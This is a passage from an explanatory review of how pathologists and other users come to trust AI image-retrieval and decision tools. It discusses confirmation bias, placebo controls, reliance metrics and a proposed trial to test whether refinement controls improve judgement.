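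This kind of test can show which part of the image produced a match, but not whether the match matters. Suppose the search keeps returning cases of PIN, the abnormal growth that made one pathologist doubt their own reading. If the pathologist crops out a corner of the image and the PIN cases disappear, that corner may have contained either PIN or a harmless pattern that resembles it. The pathologist has to examine the corner again to find out which. Someone who takes the disappearance as proof of a software error could discard a correct warning.

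Clinicians who used a different interactive tool also based their trust on checking. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) describes a study of AICare, which makes predictions for nephrology and obstetrics patients and lets clinicians inspect the values behind them. The 16 clinicians' average trust rating was 5.18 out of 7. Senior clinicians checked the output significantly more than junior ones, and their average rating was slightly higher (5.37 against 4.94). This fits the idea that checking builds trust, but with only nine senior and seven junior clinicians, the difference in ratings could easily be chance. Trust also grew when the tool's reasoning matched established medical knowledge, so clinicians might have trusted it because it agreed with them.

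Showing past cases may itself help people reject bad advice. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports an experiment in which 26 participants made decisions about text and tables of data with an AI's help. When they saw two similar examples with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each, they relied less on wrong predictions and did better than either people or the AI alone. The true answers probably mattered, because they could reveal that the AI had been wrong about a similar case. A retrieval system shows the diagnosis for each past case but normally makes no prediction to compare with it.

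### How refinement can confirm a mistaken diagnosis

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks. Refinement tools let this bias affect search results unusually directly, because the user's request helps determine what the system retrieves.

In the two-coordinate example, raising the fusion slider by 0.5 moved case C, which has the wrong diagnosis, from last place to first. A pathologist who already suspects that the patient has case C's diagnosis could raise the slider to check, and take the new ranking as support even though the patient's tissue hasn't changed.

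The example tool carries a greater risk because it replaces the query with the average of the chosen results. If a pathologist picks two clear images of Gleason grade 4, the next list will probably contain more grade 4 images, even if the patient has grade 3. One pathologist in the trial described feeling more assured when the tool returned "more of the same". But a list supports a diagnosis only if it would have been different if the diagnosis were wrong.

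The check would be fairer if the pathologist also picked two good examples of grade 3, the competing diagnosis, and compared both lists with the patient's tissue. Moving a slider in both directions, as some of the pathologists did with borderline images, serves the same purpose.

Cai and colleagues recognised the danger. They found no evidence that decisions had become worse, though the trial was too small for this to be very reassuring. They suggest that the software could highlight refinements the user has not tried, or point out when an adjustment has strengthened the evidence for a diagnosis the user is not focusing on. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke (2022), in *AI in the hands of imperfect users*, similarly propose that medical AI in general could use brief questions or a checklist to encourage doctors to reflect before they accept its output.

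Pathologists seem to give more weight to AI output that agrees with them. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's prediction on the screen. They moved closer to the AI's advice when it resembled their mistaken first estimate, and they were generally more confident when the two agreed. Time pressure made them rely more on the AI overall but appeared to weaken their tendency to follow advice that resembled their earlier mistakes.

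The rise in confidence is better evidence that agreement had an effect than the closeness of the second estimates to the AI's. An expert who ignored the AI and repeated the first estimate would also end up close to an AI that happened to agree.

Rosbach and colleagues also describe two earlier studies of doctors. In one, doctors assessed the risk of recurring ear infections, and almost none changed a wrong decision after an AI had confirmed it. Such cases made up two thirds of all errors. In the other, 13% of psychiatrists looked mainly for information supporting their first diagnosis, which made a wrong diagnosis more likely. None of these studies involved image retrieval, but a refinement tool could combine the two problems by letting doctors search for images that support their first diagnosis and then presenting those images as the software's output.

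### Controls that do nothing

People may also value a control that has no useful effect. In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues (2018) gave people controls for a social media feed, some of which worked and some of which behaved randomly. People were more satisfied with the feed when they had a control, whether or not it worked. If pathologists reacted in the same way, a slider could raise their ratings without improving the search.

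A larger retest greatly weakens this explanation. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) gave 762 people a Twitter feed with no control, a slider that filtered posts by popularity, a slider that only shuffled them, or a button that swapped the first two threads. The original study had found that a fake slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a 7-point scale. In the retest, providing a slider raised it by an estimated 0.13 points, and very probably by less than 0.45. Vaccaro worked on both studies.

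Fewer than a third of the people who had a slider used it, which partly explains the small average effect. Those who used one, whether real or fake, were slightly more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the original effect may not have been a pure placebo, because the first study showed only ten posts at a time and even a random slider gave people something new to read.

The placebo effect therefore seems too small to explain a rise of 1.3 points in capability or 3.2 points in benevolence. The comparison is rough, since using a Twitter feed for one minute is very different from diagnosing cancer. A random slider in a medical search could also be useful by accident, because it would bring up cases the user had not seen.

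Vaccaro and colleagues also found that when a feed did not match people's expectations, they often blamed themselves, even if the control was random. This finding may matter more for calibration. A pathologist who gets a poor list after moving a slider might likewise conclude that the setting was wrong and try again. Sometimes that will be correct, as it was for the pathologist who noticed that all the chosen examples contained a lot of stroma. At other times the scanner or the stain will be at fault, and users who blame themselves will keep trusting the search more than they should.

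### People use algorithms more when they can modify them

Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether control makes people more willing to use an algorithm they know is imperfect. Participants forecast students' percentiles on a maths test. They learned that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and then chose whether to use the model or only their own forecasts to earn a bonus.

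In the first study, with 288 participants in a university laboratory, only 32% of those who could not change the model's forecasts chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% did. The second study varied the size of the permitted adjustment among 816 online participants:

| Permitted change to each forecast | Share choosing the model |
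| --- | --- |
| None | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |

Almost as many people chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by two percentiles as when they could adjust them by ten, although an adjustment of two can remove only a small part of an average error of 17.5. People seem to have wanted some control, without much regard for how much error it would let them correct. In a third study, everyone had the same model, but people who had been free to modify its forecasts were also more likely to believe that it was better than they were.

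In these experiments, participants who could adjust the model chose it more often, and they made smaller errors because it forecast better than most of them did. Dietvorst and colleagues did not test a model that forecast worse than most participants. If people are just as willing to use a poor model when they can adjust it, their decisions would get worse.

Tschandl and colleagues measured how wrong advice affects diagnostic accuracy. In their skin cancer study, 155 participants saw a neural network's probabilities for seven diagnoses, and their accuracy rose by a median of 9.5%. The researchers then switched the probabilities whenever the network favoured the correct diagnosis, so that a random wrong diagnosis came first. This turned the median gain into a loss of 6.3%. Participants in every experience group were vulnerable, including those with more than ten years.

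Tschandl and colleagues concluded that people who trust an AI enough to benefit from it are also vulnerable when it fails. They left open whether making the AI easier to interpret would reduce the harm. Their experiment altered probabilities but did not test misleading images or user controls. Retrieved images might do less harm when the mismatch is visible, and more when they look right but carry the wrong diagnosis. The three orbital cases in which radiologists did worse with retrieval do not settle this, because we don't know why they did worse.

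### A controlled test with photographs of birds

The closest experiment to the one medical retrieval needs was on bird identification. *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) tested a classifier that identifies a bird by finding the 50 most similar photographs in its training set and comparing them with the new photograph patch by patch. Participants saw the predicted species and five supporting photographs, then accepted or rejected the prediction. The researchers chose the photographs so that half of the predictions were wrong.

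Some participants saw only this fixed display. Others could also select which parts of the bird the classifier should compare, much as a pathologist crops to a gland, and see a new prediction with new supporting photographs. They did this about twice per bird on average. The 18 participants, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions.

| | Fixed display | Adjustable display |
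| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted the prediction when it was right | 85.2% | 86.8% |
| Accepted the prediction when it was wrong | 39.9% | 40.6% |
| Difference between the two | 45.3 points | 46.2 points |
| Correct decisions overall | 72.7% | 73.6% |

Control made almost no difference. Participants became neither noticeably better at spotting wrong predictions nor noticeably more willing to accept them.

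Participants seem to have treated a stable answer as a reliable one, which may explain why testing the software did not help more. A classifier can make the same mistake from several parts of the same bird. Participants accepted the original wrong prediction 47% of the time when it stayed the same after they changed the selected patches, but only 35% of the time when their changes led the classifier to the right species. This difference does not prove that stability caused the acceptance, because the birds that produced stable errors may also have been harder to identify.

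Nguyen and colleagues point out that most of the birds were clearly visible in the middle of the photograph, so users had little to correct. Pathologists often face an image in which the largest feature is irrelevant, so they may gain more from redirecting the search. They also know much more about tissue than machine-learning students are likely to know about birds. The experiment is therefore a reason not to assume that control improves judgement, but it is only weak evidence about what would happen in a pathology department.

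### The missing replication

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the SMILY trial, or a controlled test in which clinicians search medical images with and without refinement tools while researchers vary the quality of the results. A small study in a specialist journal could have gone unnoticed. An independent replication would be particularly valuable because the original researchers all worked at Google, which built the software.

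Researchers have known about the question since at least 2020, when Tschandl and colleagues cited the SMILY results and called for tests of a wider range of layouts after their own retrieval display had failed to help. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (Krakowski, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 studies of clinicians using AI, from a search that ended in August 2022. Only two of the studies used image retrieval, and only Tschandl and colleagues' compared different ways of presenting the AI's output. Wang and colleagues' newer PathSearch trial compared diagnoses only with and without retrieved slides, a design that can measure the value of retrieval but not of user control.

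### Measuring appropriate reliance

A trust questionnaire cannot replace a record of what clinicians do with good and bad results. Researchers who study reliance often use two measures, both of which require the user to make a decision before seeing the AI's advice:

relative AI reliance = (wrong first decisions changed to follow correct advice) / (all wrong first decisions followed by correct advice)

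relative self-reliance = (correct first decisions kept despite wrong advice) / (all correct first decisions followed by wrong advice)

Appropriate reliance requires high scores on both measures. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignores it gets the opposite scores.

The measures also help explain why past cases can be both helpful and risky. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports higher relative AI reliance when people saw examples than when they saw which features had influenced the AI, meaning that examples made them more willing to correct their own mistakes. The paper also warns that good examples can mislead, and describes an earlier study in which domain experts were especially likely to accept a wrong recommendation when the examples shown with it were correct.

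The Zurich skin study came close to providing these measures for image retrieval. Its participants corrected 66% of their wrong diagnoses and kept 96% of their correct ones. But these figures combine searches that pointed to the right diagnosis with searches that pointed to a wrong one. The 96% therefore does not measure how often participants kept a correct diagnosis when the retrieved images contradicted it.

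A ranked list also does not give a single recommendation, since its cases can have different diagnoses. An evaluator can deal with this by preparing result sets in advance and classing each as helpful or misleading by whether it points to the correct diagnosis. The simplest measure of trust calibration is then how often users follow each kind.

Suppose clinicians see 70 helpful result sets and 30 misleading ones. For simplicity, assume that a decision is sound whenever a clinician follows a helpful set or rejects a misleading one, and unsound otherwise. The numbers in this table are invented.

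| | No controls | Controls that give false assurance | Controls that improve judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful sets followed, of 70 | 60 (86%) | 66 (94%) | 66 (94%) |
| Misleading sets followed, of 30 | 20 (67%) | 26 (87%) | 14 (47%) |
| Sets followed in total | 80 | 92 | 80 |
| Sound decisions | 70 | 70 | 82 |
| Difference between the two rates | 19 points | 8 points | 48 points |

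Without controls, the clinicians make 70 sound decisions, 60 by following helpful sets and 10 by rejecting misleading ones. With the controls that give false assurance, they follow six more sets of each kind, which adds six sound decisions and removes six. The total stays at 70, but reliance rises from 80 to 92. The clinicians also distinguish less well between good and bad results, because the gap between the rates at which they follow helpful and misleading sets shrinks from 19 to 8 percentage points. An evaluator who measured only trust and accuracy would see trust rise and accuracy stay the same, which is the pattern Cai and colleagues reported. Their results are equally compatible with controls that improve judgement slightly.

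The harm from false assurance would appear if the search got worse. Suppose the hospital changes its scanner and half of the result sets become misleading, but clinicians keep following each kind of result set at the same rate as before. Out of 100 decisions, about 60 would be sound without controls, compared with 54 with controls that give false assurance. Equal accuracy in a trial therefore does not guarantee equal accuracy after installation.

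The last column shows why total reliance is also a poor measure. The clinicians follow 80 sets, the same number as without controls, but they are better at choosing which ones to follow.

### A test that would decide

To separate better judgement from false assurance, researchers would have to vary the quality of the results and the user's control independently. This is harder than it sounds, because a user with working controls can turn a misleading list into a helpful one. That is a real benefit of the tools, but it is different from judging a given list more accurately. A suitable trial could proceed as follows:

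1. **Confirm the diagnoses.** Choose cases whose diagnoses rest on stronger evidence than one pathologist's opinion, such as further testing or follow-up, and include some that are difficult.

2. **Prepare two archives for each case.** One contains good matches with the correct diagnosis. The other lacks them and contains look-alikes with a wrong diagnosis, so that no adjustment can find a helpful list. The look-alikes should come from real search failures, such as those caused by stain or scanner, because clinicians would easily reject random images.

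3. **Record a first diagnosis.** Each clinician diagnoses the case unaided and states how confident they are.

4. **Assign the controls at random.** One group gets the original ranked list, and another gets the same list with working refinement tools. A third group has no tools but sees the final list that someone in the second group produced. If the third group does as well as the second, the benefit comes from better lists. If the second does better, using the controls has improved the clinicians' judgement.

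5. **Record the second diagnosis and trust for every case.** Clinicians should rate how far they trust these particular results, not the software as a whole. Calibrated trust would appear as a clear difference between the ratings for helpful and misleading results.

6. **Compare the following rates.** If control raises the rate for helpful lists and lowers it for misleading ones, it improves calibration. If it raises both by similar amounts, it mainly increases reliance.

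The trial would also need many more decisions than the SMILY study's 72. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 19 to 8 points in the invented example, researchers would need about 310 decisions for each combination of result quality and control. The groups with and without tools would therefore need about 1,240 decisions, or 20 cases for each of 62 pathologists. The third group would add about 620 decisions and 31 pathologists. The trial would probably need somewhat more than this, because decisions by the same person tend to resemble each other. Recruiting that many pathologists would be expensive but not unrealistic, given that Tschandl and colleagues recruited 302 people online for their skin cancer study.
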